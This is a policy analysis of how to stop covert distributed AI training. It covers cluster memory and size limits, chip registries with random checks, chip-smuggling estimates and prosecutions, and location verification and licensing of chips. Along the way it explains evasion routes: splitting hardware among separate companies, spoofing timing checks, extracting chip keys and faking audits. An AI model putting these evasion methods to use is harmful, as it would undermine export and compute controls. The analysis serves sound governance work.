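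Even the 50% figure applies only to some evaders. Three of Rahman's seven cheapest configurations, those for 10^24 FLOP, the compute of GPT-5 and 10^26 FLOP, use nodes of 16 H100s. These nodes have exactly 1,280 GB of memory, so they remain lawful without registration. The memory limit would therefore do nothing to stop the $1.6 million network that exceeds the agreement's ceiling. It affects only the four configurations in between, which use GH200s or A100s.

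The estimate also depends on the evader having a slow connection. Rahman calculates that at 300 megabits per second, the cheapest way to reach 10^25 FLOP already uses nodes of 16 H100s and costs $18.6 million. The resulting model would be worse, with a quality-adjusted compute of 4.5×10^24 FLOP instead of 6.4×10^24, but the memory limit would not increase its cost. Rahman considers it infeasible to keep evaders from buying faster connections.

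The limit makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it. Anyone may still own 16 H100s unregistered, and evaders can buy as many sets of 16 as they can afford and hide. Rahman accepts this and rates the measure as moderately effective against both states and private groups. An extra cost of $15 million would deter some private groups but no state. The additional nodes are probably the greater obstacle, because each one needs premises, purchases and people to maintain it.

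The limit also mainly reduces the quality of the model. An evader can still exceed a compute threshold that counts every operation performed, as the proposed agreement's does, but the model would be less dangerous than one trained with the same compute at a single site.

### Who would have to register

Rahman rates the burden of the memory limit on everyone else as low. Research workstations with four to eight chips, servers with 640 GB and rendering farms would all fall well below it, and only clusters with 4,000 GB or more, "usually 17 or more specialized AI chips", would have to register. The 4,000 GB figure can't be right, since the proposed limit is 1,280 GB and a cluster of 17 H100s has only 1,360 GB.

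The 640 GB figure is the memory of a server with eight A100s or H100s, and newer servers hold much more. An eight-chip server exceeds the memory limit if each chip has more than 160 GB, and the speed limit if each chip is more than twice as fast as an H100. Eight GH200s stay under both limits, with 1,152 GB. Eight GB200s exceed both, with 1,536 GB and the speed of 18 H100s. A company would therefore have to register if it bought a single server of that generation, like those expected of Covenant-72B's participants.

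The memory limit also requires owners of small clusters of cheap, old chips to register. Under the speed limit alone, an owner of A100s would have to register at 51 chips, which cost about $357,000 at Rahman's prices. The memory limit lowers the threshold to 17 chips, which cost $119,000. A university group with three second-hand A100 servers would have to register, although its 24 chips together are less than half as fast as 16 H100s.

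According to Rahman, rendering farms are exempt because their graphics cards use GDDR, which is cheaper than the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on AI chips. But the amended definition refers to "accelerator memory" without specifying the type. If GDDR counts, 41 cards with 32 GB each would exceed the limit. A large farm could exceed the speed limit in any case. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so between 48 and 160 ordinary PCs would match 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues decline to draw a firm line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and would monitor any cluster above the limit whose chips could be set up to train or run AI.

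Nobody appears to have published a count of the owners who would have to register. Epoch AI's figure of 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide sets an upper bound of about 980,000 clusters, if every cluster were just large enough to be covered. The true number is much lower, because a few large data centres hold most of the chips. If 1% of the world's capacity were in clusters averaging 50 H100-equivalents, there would be about 3,100 small clusters, more than four times the 700-odd nuclear facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors. At 5%, there would be nearly 16,000. A government could survey universities, hospitals and small cloud companies before choosing a limit, which would narrow the range considerably.

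The burden on each owner depends on what registration involves. BIS asked for a quarterly report, which even a small laboratory could manage. Scher and colleagues ask for a great deal more:

- Each country lists the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every covered cluster, and updates the list at least every 90 days.
- Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the approval of the agreement's technical body.
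- Broken chips count as working ones until officials have certified their destruction.
- Inspectors, cameras or other devices continuously check how the chips are used.
- Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents move to shared, monitored facilities.

Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, and governments might offer cheap electricity or buy the hardware. Scher and colleagues argue that this isn't too onerous, since many people already rent computing power in the cloud. It would be harder on a hospital that keeps patient records on its own premises, or on researchers who experiment with the hardware itself. Rahman's "low" rating is reasonable for a reporting duty, but not for a rule that requires owners to move their machines off-site.

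### What counts as one cluster

An owner can stay under any size limit by dividing the hardware, so the legal definition of a cluster matters as much as the number. BIS's proposed definition was based only on connections. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* quotes it as covering machines "transitively connected" by links above 300 gigabits per second. If machine A has such a link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. This works well for data centres, but Rahman's evader uses links of 100 megabits per second, which are 3,000 times slower. A threshold low enough to catch those links would also group a large share of the computers on the internet into one cluster.

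Scher and colleagues add location as a separate test. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building form a cluster even if no cable connects them. Officials can check this by looking, so it is the easiest part of the definition to enforce. However, if two university groups with 16 H100s each share a building, each is within the limit alone but together they exceed it. The definition doesn't make clear which group would have to register, or whether a campus counts as one building. A commercial data centre with many small customers raises the same question, although there the operator could register for everyone.

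The wording is also too broad. It defines a covered cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, but the tests of location and connection apply only to "networked cluster". Read literally, "any set of AI chips" includes chips scattered across a country and owned by unrelated people. Scher and colleagues can't mean this, since they expressly allow small, separate stocks of chips to remain unmonitored. A final text would have to say that such scattered chips don't count as a covered cluster.

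The agreement prohibits countries from breaking up clusters to escape registration. It also prohibits anyone from networking unregistered chips into a larger cluster or rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring. These clauses clearly apply to an owner who splits an existing cluster. If someone builds small sites from the start, however, no cluster has been split, and a prosecutor would again have to prove that the sites work together.

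A legislator could avoid that problem by applying the limit to the total computing power one owner controls. Rahman's 34-node network contains 544 GH200s, or 34 times the limit, so its developer would break the rule by failing to register, even if no one could show that the sites exchanged data. But the rule would also cover more innocent owners. For example, a company with 200 powerful workstations in 20 offices might own the equivalent of 20 to 67 H100s. A separate, higher limit of 100 H100-equivalents for an owner's total would exempt that company but still cover the seven-node network that matches DeepSeek-V3, which has 112 GH200s. The two-node network would also be exempt.

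Owner-wide totals are only as accurate as the regulator's knowledge of who owns each site. An evader could hold each site through a different company, and the regulator would then need financial records to trace the sites to one owner.

### Changing the limit over time

Any fixed limit becomes too generous as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues reason that if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the largest acceptable unregistered cluster does too. Sixteen H100s would become five after a year and about one after two and a half years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of progress from threefold to 60-fold a year, and at the fastest rate the limit would fall below one H100 in about eight months. At the 50% a year that Rahman assumes under a strict agreement, the limit would take almost seven years to fall that far. The size limit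 therefore can't last without the agreement's restrictions on research into more efficient training methods, including distributed training.

Because the limit is measured in H100s, it stays fixed as chips improve, and more ordinary equipment will reach it. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 37% a year, hardware that cost $500,000 in 2025 will cost about $100,000 five years later. Many more small companies and laboratories would then own enough hardware to have to register. Raising the limit to spare them would let evaders add the same amount of unregistered capacity at every site.

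Someone must therefore have the power to change the size limit quickly. BIS expected to update its technical conditions as technology advanced. Under the proposed agreement, the head of the technical body could change the limit at once if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, and either could veto the change. A government with many small clusters could use that veto to block a reduction.

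Barnett sees the memory limit as the first response to distributed training and a smaller cluster size as the next, though the smaller size would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Scher and colleagues suggest eight H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit. A single site would then need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the memory limit also fell by half, to 640 GB, the largest model per node would have about 45 billion parameters. Halving the model also halves its ideal amount of training text, so the largest efficient run would fall to a quarter, or about 2.5×10^23 FLOP. Tightening the memory limit therefore weakens an evader's model faster than tightening the speed limit does.

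The burden would fall on ordinary research. One server with eight H100s would be exactly at both limits, so its owner would have to register before adding another chip. Servers with eight GH200s would no longer be exempt. In consumer hardware, the speed limit would correspond to 24 to 80 PCs in one building, about as many as in a school computer room.

Officials probably could not enforce a lower limit either, as they would already struggle to enforce the current one. Scher and colleagues would require all owners to report on the first day, but they expect the authorities to need 100 days to start monitoring every cluster above 100 H100-equivalents, and two years for those between 16 and 100. A two-year training run could be finished by then. Even inspections and sales records are less reliable for these smaller clusters. The methods they still consider very useful within a country are mandatory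 reporting, payments to owners who hand over their chips, undercover operations and surveillance of the black market.

Some of these methods intrude on people who have done nothing wrong, and a lower limit would affect more of them. Scher and colleagues list no method that works for single chips and set no date for registering them. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they consider it morally undesirable even if it were possible.

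## Registering chips and counting the ones that go missing

Any limit on an owner's total computing power depends on a chip registry, an official record of who holds each AI chip. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has enforced its export controls without one. The closest it came was a 1990s rule that required US exporters to report where they had shipped high-performance computers. *AI chip smuggling into China*, a 2023 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that this rule has fallen out of use.

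Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald designed a modern version in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They wanted to keep chips out of China, so their registry would list only exported chips. A registry meant to catch illicit training would also have to list chips that never leave the country.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

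Put together, the published designs work like this:

1. **Manufacture.** The chipmaker gives every chip a unique identifier and enters it in the registry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours a cryptographic identifier in the hardware or firmware, which is harder to copy than a printed serial number.
2. **Sale.** The seller reports the chip's model and identifier, the end user, and the building that will house it.
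3. **Transfer.** Anyone who resells or moves the chip updates the record.
4. **Failure, loss and disposal.** The owner reports any chip that breaks, disappears or goes for scrap.
5. **Random checks.** Every two weeks, officials draw identifiers at random. The owners must produce those chips at short notice, either on site or by posting them to a government office. Staff confirm each chip's identity, look for tampering and return it within a day or two.
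6. **Follow-up.** If an owner can't produce a chip, officials investigate that owner and any previous ones, and can block further purchases.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds a rule that the last recorded holder of a missing chip is liable for it. This gives sellers a strong reason to record each sale promptly and check who is buying.

Fist and Grunewald estimate that a pilot would cost under $1 million and a full programme $11 million to $12 million a year, mostly for staff in 30 offices around the world. BIS spent about $55 million on all export enforcement in 2024. According to IAPS, exporters would each need about one full-time employee, because the large vendors already track their sales with software.

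The same two researchers proposed a narrower version in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Companies would notify BIS within a month whenever more than 100 controlled items changed owner or location in a transaction involving a foreign party or place. BIS could require this without new money or legal powers. It would learn about large transfers, but nobody would have to report a purchase of 16 chips, or any purchase within the United States. Scher and Thiergart think a government could set up a full registry of chip owners and locations in less than a year.

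Registries also raise privacy questions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests limiting registries to types or quantities of chips that individuals rarely buy, and Fist and Grunewald would exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer. That exemption is reasonable if the worry is a Chinese supercomputer, but it is a serious gap if the worry is distributed training, because 68 exempt purchases would equip Rahman's 34-node network.

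### Comparing production with declared stock

Once a registry is running, the regulator can check it against the number of chips that exist:

missing chips = (opening stock + chips produced − chips destroyed) − declared stock

Ansari compares this to how inspectors account for nuclear material. The production figure should be the most reliable part, because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips more advanced than 14 nanometres in 2023. Building a secret plant near the state of the art would be extremely difficult.

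The number of destroyed chips is much harder to verify. Fist and Grunewald estimate that about 5% of data-centre chips fail each year. At that rate, about 785,000 chips would fail each year in a world stock of 15.7 million, counting each H100-equivalent as one chip. If one in a thousand failure reports were false, 785 working chips would disappear from the record, more than the 544 needed for the 34-node network. A registry therefore needs proof of destruction, such as the return of the broken chip to its maker.

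The comparison can reveal large gaps but not small ones. Losing track of one registered chip in a thousand would leave 15,700 chips unaccounted for, enough for 28 such networks.

### Why spreading out a run makes it easier to catch

Rahman thinks a registry works especially well against distributed training, because a distributed run wastes compute and needs more chips. A single site could do the work of the 544-chip network with about 200 chips at the same 40% utilisation. The simulated 10^26 FLOP run uses 75,296 H100s, while a single site would need about 2,000, because the distributed chips probably spend most of their time waiting for data. Each extra chip is another purchase to explain and another identifier that officials might draw in a sample.

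Fist and Grunewald give a formula for the number of random checks. If N chips are missing from a stock of S, then n checks will all miss them with probability (1 − N/S)^n. The number of checks needed to find at least one with confidence p is therefore:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

They wanted to detect 10,000 missing chips in a stock of a million, which takes 229 checks for 90% confidence. An evader's network can have far fewer than 10,000 chips, and the world's stock is now much larger than a million. The table applies the formula to Rahman's simulated runs, with a stock of 15.7 million chips. The last column assumes 30,000 checks a year, the full capacity of the programme that Fist and Grunewald costed.

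| Simulated run (FLOP) | Chips | Share of world stock | Checks for a 90% chance of drawing one | Chance of drawing one in 740 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 32 | 0.0002% | 1.1 million | 12% |
| 3.3×10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 112 | 0.0007% | 323,000 | 35% |
| 10^25 | 544 | 0.0035% | 66,000 | 88% |
| 2.1×10^25 (GPT-4) | 1,616 | 0.01% | 22,000 | Over 99% |
| 10^26 | 75,296 | 0.48% | 480 | Over 99% |

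At $200 a check, running the programme at full capacity would cost about $17 million a year. That is good value for an 88% chance of catching a 10^25 FLOP run, and officials would be able to trace one missing chip to its seller and the rest of the batch. The chance of detection will fall as the world's stock of chips grows, unless the number of checks grows too. Officials could improve it by checking risky buyers more often than trusted cloud companies.

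These figures apply only to chips that have left their registered holder. If an evader registers the chips truthfully through 34 separate companies, each company can show its 16 chips when asked, and the random checks find nothing wrong.

### How many chips smugglers have taken into China

The best evidence on determined evaders comes from chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power. These figures exclude chips abroad that Chinese customers rent remotely, which is generally legal.

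Epoch made this estimate in two ways. It began with a list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up most of the total, and Epoch discounted both. It counted between half and all of the servers in a case involving the American manufacturer Super Micro, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips that seem to be missing from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Taking the midpoints reduces the total to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch also assumed that the reports were about 80% accurate, which leaves roughly 150,000, and that only about a quarter of smuggling becomes known, which raises the estimate to 600,000. This is close to the median of 530,000 from Epoch's full simulation.

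The other approach starts with dealers inside China. Following earlier work at CNAS, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then raised the result to allow for buyers who don't use dealers. This gave a median of 700,000 chips, which Epoch combined with the estimate from the first approach.

The first estimate depends most on the detection rate, which is also its least supported input. Epoch based that rate partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its report gives the range as 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a footnote. The agreement between the two approaches is weaker support than it seems, because some cases appear in both and much of the evidence comes from the same newspaper investigations. Still, even the low end of the estimate for missing chips would be a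 large failure of enforcement.

Few people expected smuggling on this scale. In 2023, Fist and Grunewald thought a concerted effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, although their simulations allowed for hundreds of thousands. IAPS put the chance that smugglers would move more than 25,000 chips in 2025, if they tried, at about one in five. Epoch's central estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips. Rahman rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states, but those ratings could prove as optimistic as the smuggling forecasts.

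### What prosecutors and customs officers have caught

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, including a senior vice president, in the largest chip-smuggling case so far. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the indictment accuses them of steering $2.5 billion of server orders through a company in Southeast Asia and sending at least $510 million of those servers on to China. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that the executive pleaded not guilty. It also reports the arrest of Greg Lui, a Californian whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

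An earlier investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, became public on 8 December 2025 (The Wire China, 2026). Epoch's list includes Hao Global, a company in that case, with 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) describes another case, in which a front company called Janford Realtor allegedly exported hundreds of chips.

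Malaysian customs officers have intercepted shipments of AI chips before they left the country. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that officers found 72 servers worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport on 5 June 2026 and 30 more, worth over $12 million, on 15 October. They suspect that the same network was behind both shipments and link it to at least five cases. Nobody has disclosed the type of chip or the final buyer.

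The table compares these cases with Epoch's estimates. The figures for Lui assume that each server held eight chips and cost $281,000, the price he allegedly paid per server in one order.

| Case | Value | H100-equivalents | Share of Epoch's central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, all orders | $2.5 billion | 141,000 | 21% |
| Super Micro, servers the indictment traces to China | $510 million | 29,000 | 4% |
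| Greg Lui | Over $300 million | 8,500 | 1.3% |
| Operation Gatekeeper (Hao Global) | Not stated | 1,776 | 0.3% |
| Malaysian seizures, June and October 2026 | About $25 million | About 1,400 | 0.3% of a year's flow at the 2025 rate |

The cases on Epoch's list, including unproven allegations and press reports, add up to 43% of the central estimate, 97% of the low estimate and 18% of the high one. But in most of these cases the chips were already gone. A prosecution two years later may deter the next smuggler, but an evader could have finished training by then. The Malaysian seizures did stop chips in transit, but only a tiny part of the flow.

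BIS has few staff to improve its enforcement. In 2025, CNAS found that a single US export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and that smugglers could probably spend more than 15 times what BIS could spend on enforcing the chip controls. By December 2026, the Commerce Department had said it would require licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, with some exceptions, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

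### What a state or a company could obtain

The 75,296 H100s in Rahman's 10^26 FLOP run equal 26% of Epoch's low estimate and 11% of the central one. If prosecutors are right, the Super Micro orders alone involved about 80,000 chips, many of them faster than H100s. A state could therefore plausibly have assembled the hardware for even the largest simulated run while the United States was trying to prevent it. But it would have had to outbid or commandeer many separate buyers. One dealer told reporters that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

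A state also decides how honestly to run its own part of a registry. Epoch notes that selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal within China, so Beijing would have to start recording a trade it now permits. China can also get chips from Huawei. CNAS cites reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made enough components for Huawei to build 750,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 910C chips. Comparing production with stock would work in China only if foreign inspectors could count what Chinese factories make.

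A company in a country that enforces the registry would find 75,000 chips much harder to get. It would need a smuggling operation about as large as the one alleged at Super Micro, which ended in arrests. The 544 chips for the 10^25 run would be easier to get. One broker arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company, enough for four 34-node networks. Smuggled chips also cost little more than legal ones in 2024 and arrived within weeks. But those dealers sold to buyers in China, whom American prosecutors couldn't reach. Prosecutors could reach a company in California and any local supplier who sold to it off the record.

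A registry offers little protection at the proposed agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP, even against small organisations. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about half a year. That is more than the 32 chips in the two-node network that passes the limit.

All this is only partial evidence about how well a registry would work, because BIS had no reliable record of where exported chips were supposed to be. A smuggler usually had to satisfy an inspector once, if at all. In the case of the 2,400 H100s, the broker rented space for the chips in a Malaysian data centre in case Nvidia's staff came to look, then shipped them to China some weeks later. Under a registry with random checks, the registered owner might have to produce any of those chips at any time in the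 following years. That should make smuggling riskier than it has been.

Some of the smugglers' methods would also work against a registry. The FBI says the Super Micro defendants used fake equipment to pass audits. Gregory Allen, in written testimony to the House science committee, described smugglers who copied serial numbers from servers they had already sent to China. Inspectors would therefore have to read the chip's own identity rather than rely on a label. Fist and Grunewald's proposal includes a plug-in scanner and a high-resolution camera for this, which together cost $10,000. Their postal checks would also catch a dummy server, since the owner has to hand over the real chip.

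### Chips sold before the registry begins

A new registry would start with millions of chips already in use and no record of who has them. Waiting for those chips to wear out would take too long, because at a failure rate of 5% a year, half would still work after 13 years.

IAPS cites two estimates of how many A100s were in China in May 2023, one of 40,000 to 50,000 and the other of 200,000. Buyers had imported most of them legally before the controls began. Rahman's cheapest way to match the compute of Llama 3.1-405B uses 31,250 A100s, so even at the lower estimate, China would have had enough without any smuggling.

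A single training run can use different types of chip. Rahman warns that a developer could therefore add unregistered older chips to its registered ones and exceed a compute threshold unnoticed. A regulator who looked only at the registry would underestimate what that developer could train.

Sellers' records are the natural place to start, because Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95% of the AI chip market. Maruccia reports that, according to a spokesman, the company tracks all its chip transactions, including sales of older models on secondary markets. That claim is hard to reconcile with the scale of smuggling, and CNAS found that exporters have limited knowledge of what happens further down their distribution networks. The records should at least show how many chips Nvidia sold and who first bought them. Officials could then ask those buyers what they did with the chips.

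A government could next set a declaration period during which owners could list their chips without penalty. After the deadline, possessing an unlisted chip would be an offence, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove what the owner used it for. This would cost little and get most honest owners to register. But it would also amount to an amnesty for owners of smuggled chips, which the US government might find hard to accept while it was prosecuting the smugglers.

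Buying back old chips would be more expensive. At Rahman's price of $7,000 per A100, 50,000 chips would cost $350 million and 200,000 would cost $1.4 billion. Evaders wouldn't sell theirs, but they would find fewer second-hand chips to buy and pay more for them. Buy-backs would make most sense for cheap chips with a lot of memory, like the A100. Nobody appears to have published a costed plan for a buy-back.

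The regulator could compare the sellers' records with the owners' declarations to get an upper limit on the number of hidden chips, but that limit would probably be too high to be reassuring. If owners failed to declare 1% of the chips in the world at the end of 2025, about 157,000 would be unaccounted for, twice as many as the 10^26 FLOP run needs.

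## Verifying where a chip is and whether it may run

A chip registry records where each chip should be, but random checks would reach only about 30,000 of the world's millions of chips a year. Location verification, a technical way to confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is, would let a regulator check every working chip over the internet as often as it liked. Some researchers go further and propose chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews their permission to run.

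### How the delay limits the distance

GPS seems the obvious way to locate a chip, but satellite signals rarely reach equipment inside a data centre, and they are easy to fake. In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne (2024) cite researchers who did it for about $200. They recommend timing how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and notes the time.
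2. The chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, which proves that no other chip answered.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.
4. The delay gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The chip's maximum distance from the server is D = v × t / 2, where v is the signal's speed and t is the round-trip time. Light travels 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km of the server, or within about 1,000 km if the signal travelled through fibre.

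Busy networks, roundabout routes and the chip's own processing all add to the delay, so they can make a nearby chip seem far away, but not the reverse. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is close, while a slow one doesn't show whether it is near or far.

Brass and Aarne give an example with a server in Osaka and real network measurements. A message from a chip in a Tokyo data centre takes 4.665 milliseconds one way. A signal in fibre can travel 933 km in that time, so the chip must be within that distance of Osaka and is very unlikely to be in China. A message from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. The regulator couldn't rule out China in that case and would investigate.

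A cautious regulator might use the speed of light in empty space for the calculation, because no owner can send a signal faster, but honest owners would find that test harder to pass. The limit for the Tokyo chip would grow to 1,400 km, which would include Shanghai, although the chip never left Japan. After experiments with real delays, Brass and Aarne thought that the stricter speed might fail to clear honest chips more than half the time. Placing a server in Tokyo would avoid the problem there.

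### Accuracy and cost

Each server's measurement puts the chip somewhere inside a circle. With several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Suppose two servers are 1,200 km apart and the chip answers each in 7 milliseconds by fibre. The chip is within 700 km of both, so it must be in a lens-shaped area about 200 km wide and 720 km long. A third server off to one side could shrink that area further.

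Real measurements are less precise because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest path. Moscow and New York are about 7,500 km apart, but a message between them might travel 11,050 km through Stockholm and Munich. A message's round trip from Seoul to Shanghai takes about as long as one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. Location estimates are accurate to between 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the method. The best methods have a median error below 10 km, but only with many well-placed servers.

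Export controls need much less precision, because officials only have to know that a chip is outside the forbidden countries. A few servers each would cover North America and Western Europe, which are far from China. East Asia would need more, in some places one for each large city. Brass and Aarne expected several dozen servers to be enough and the system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A higher estimate from IAPS, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The top of that range is slightly more than the cost of Fist and Grunewald's full registry programme.

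CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found timing checks more cost-effective than physical inspections. It recommends combining them with a small number of inspections.

### Would location checks preclude distributed training?

Rahman argues that location verification would "preclude distributed training" if manufacturers built it into a large enough share of AI chips. Officials could use the reported locations to find each node, and they would notice if many chips stopped reporting. "Preclude" is too strong, because a chip's location doesn't show what the chip is doing.

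If the developer of the 34-node network registered each site truthfully through a different company, its chips would pass location checks as easily as they would pass random inspections. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* criticises export tracking on similar grounds. A chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases.

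Location checks also can't show which chips share a building. A circle with a radius of 10 km covers about three times the area of Paris and could contain thousands of registered chips. Moving a chip 100 metres changes the round-trip time by about a millionth of a second, far less than the normal variation in internet delays. Brass and Aarne accept that finding large clusters would be impractical if the error were more than several kilometres.

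Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes local verification, in which systems confirm that they are together without revealing their exact location. This could help a regulator enforce a limit on site size. It would do little to show that separate sites belong to the same distributed run, because those sites are far apart by design.

Silent chips would be a weak signal too. At Fist and Grunewald's failure rate, about 2,150 chips stop working every day worldwide, so the network's 544 chips would add only as many as fail in about six hours. Grouping silent chips by buyer and seller would give officials a better chance of noticing the network's, since a whole batch rarely fails at once.

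Location checks work much better when chips have left their registered owners, because officials could test every missing chip repeatedly instead of waiting for a random draw to pick one. The evader would have to explain every failure to answer, which would make it much harder to cheat a registry with diverted chips.

### Idle chips, silent chips and tampering

A timing check works only when the chip is switched on and connected. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) points out that these checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It suggests using them as a first alert, followed by a video or on-site inspection if a result looks wrong. A video inspection is cheaper than an on-site one but easier to stage, and an owner could now fake the footage with AI.

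A regulator must also decide how to treat chips that do not connect to its servers. Owners have good reasons to disconnect chips, such as repairs or secret work, so treating every disconnected chip as stolen would cause many false alarms. The rules could instead set a deadline after which the owner has to produce the chip or prove that it was destroyed. Without a deadline, an evader could avoid the checks by never connecting the chips.

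Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an owner with physical access to a chip might extract the secret key it uses to sign replies to location checks. A signed reply would then no longer prove where the chip was. They propose identifying each chip by the physical peculiarities of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but a regulator would need it to work on millions of chips.

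Owners can also interfere with the timing. In a 2010 experiment cited by Brass and Aarne, researchers shifted a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Later work showed that someone who controlled a third of the servers could shift it by about 700 km. Regulators can limit the damage by treating slow replies as unverified and keeping their servers out of countries they distrust. Keeping servers out would be hard under a treaty between the United States and China, because each side would want precise checks on chips deep inside the other's territory.

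Brass and Aarne conclude that no current version of location verification would be fully reliable against a capable adversary, but they think it is still worth having. They compare it to a spam filter that stops most junk mail but misses the most sophisticated. Companies that fear exposure would probably be deterred, since they would have to keep every false location plausible for years. A state that didn't mind being caught would still face extra costs and might make mistakes.

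Ansari argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident rather than impossible, which is also the standard for nuclear safeguards. This is realistic for chips, provided inspectors can sometimes examine them.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Location checks give a regulator information but don't stop anyone from using a chip. Rahman discusses offline licensing and fixed sets, two mechanisms that would prevent use. Both come from *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the American research organisation RAND.

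Under offline licensing, a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid licence from the authority. The licence covers a limited period or, in some designs, a limited amount of computation. When it runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner gets a new licence. At each renewal, the authority can ask who has the chip and where it is, and it might refuse to license a chip that failed its location check.

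This would be a serious obstacle for anyone using smuggled chips. Suppose that each licence lasts 90 days and the authority refuses to renew licences for missing chips. At the rate in Rahman's simulation, the 34-node network would deliver about 1.2×10^24 FLOP of local-equivalent compute before its chips stopped, instead of 10^25 over two years. That is still above the 10^24 limit in Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement. Licences lasting 30 days would reduce the total to about 4×10^23, but every honest owner would have to renew three times as often.

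Licensing would be less effective against an evader who lawfully holds chips through several companies, because the authority would have no obvious reason to refuse any of the companies a license. A limit on computation per chip wouldn't help either, because a chip that serves customers all day can perform as many operations as one that trains a model.

### Fixed sets

The other mechanism, the fixed set, allows high-speed communication only within an approved group of chips. If the sets were small enough, an owner couldn't secretly combine many of them into one large, fast cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a related function that would verify how a cluster is configured and could limit how many chips its owner can connect.

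Rahman claims that fixed sets would directly block the communication between nodes that DiLoCo depends on. This contradicts the rest of Rahman's analysis. DiLoCo is useful to an evader because it doesn't need fast links between nodes, and Rahman calculates that a 10^25 FLOP run could work with less than 40 megabits per second per node. Each node could be a lawful fixed set of 16 chips with an ordinary internet connection.

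To stop such a run, the mechanism would have to restrict slow connections as well. By Rahman's figures, limiting each node to 30 megabits per second would raise the hardware cost of the 10^25 FLOP run from $31 million to $119 million, and limiting it to 10 megabits would raise the cost to $2.8 billion. But at 10 megabits per second, a lawful user would need about three days to download a model of 160 billion parameters stored at 16-bit precision. Few customers would accept that, so fixed sets are better suited to enforcing a cluster threshold than to preventing distributed training.

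### What the hardware needs

The hardware for location checks is the furthest advanced. The chip needs a protected key and the ability to sign messages, and Brass and Aarne think the security modules in existing Nvidia and AMD chips could probably provide both after a firmware update. Transformer reports that location checks have been demonstrated on H100s and that IAPS estimates a rollout could take as little as six months. Others consider six months unrealistic because major changes to chip designs usually take two or three years. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replies that the processors already contain the necessary key, according to Nvidia's documentation.

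Licensing needs more. The chip must keep count of time or operations in a way the owner can't reset, and it must be able to shut itself down. Ansari compares three designs:

| Design | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small off-switches | Thousands of blocks on the chip each check the licence and can disable essential circuits | An attacker has to defeat many blocks | The blocks lie exposed across the chip's surface |
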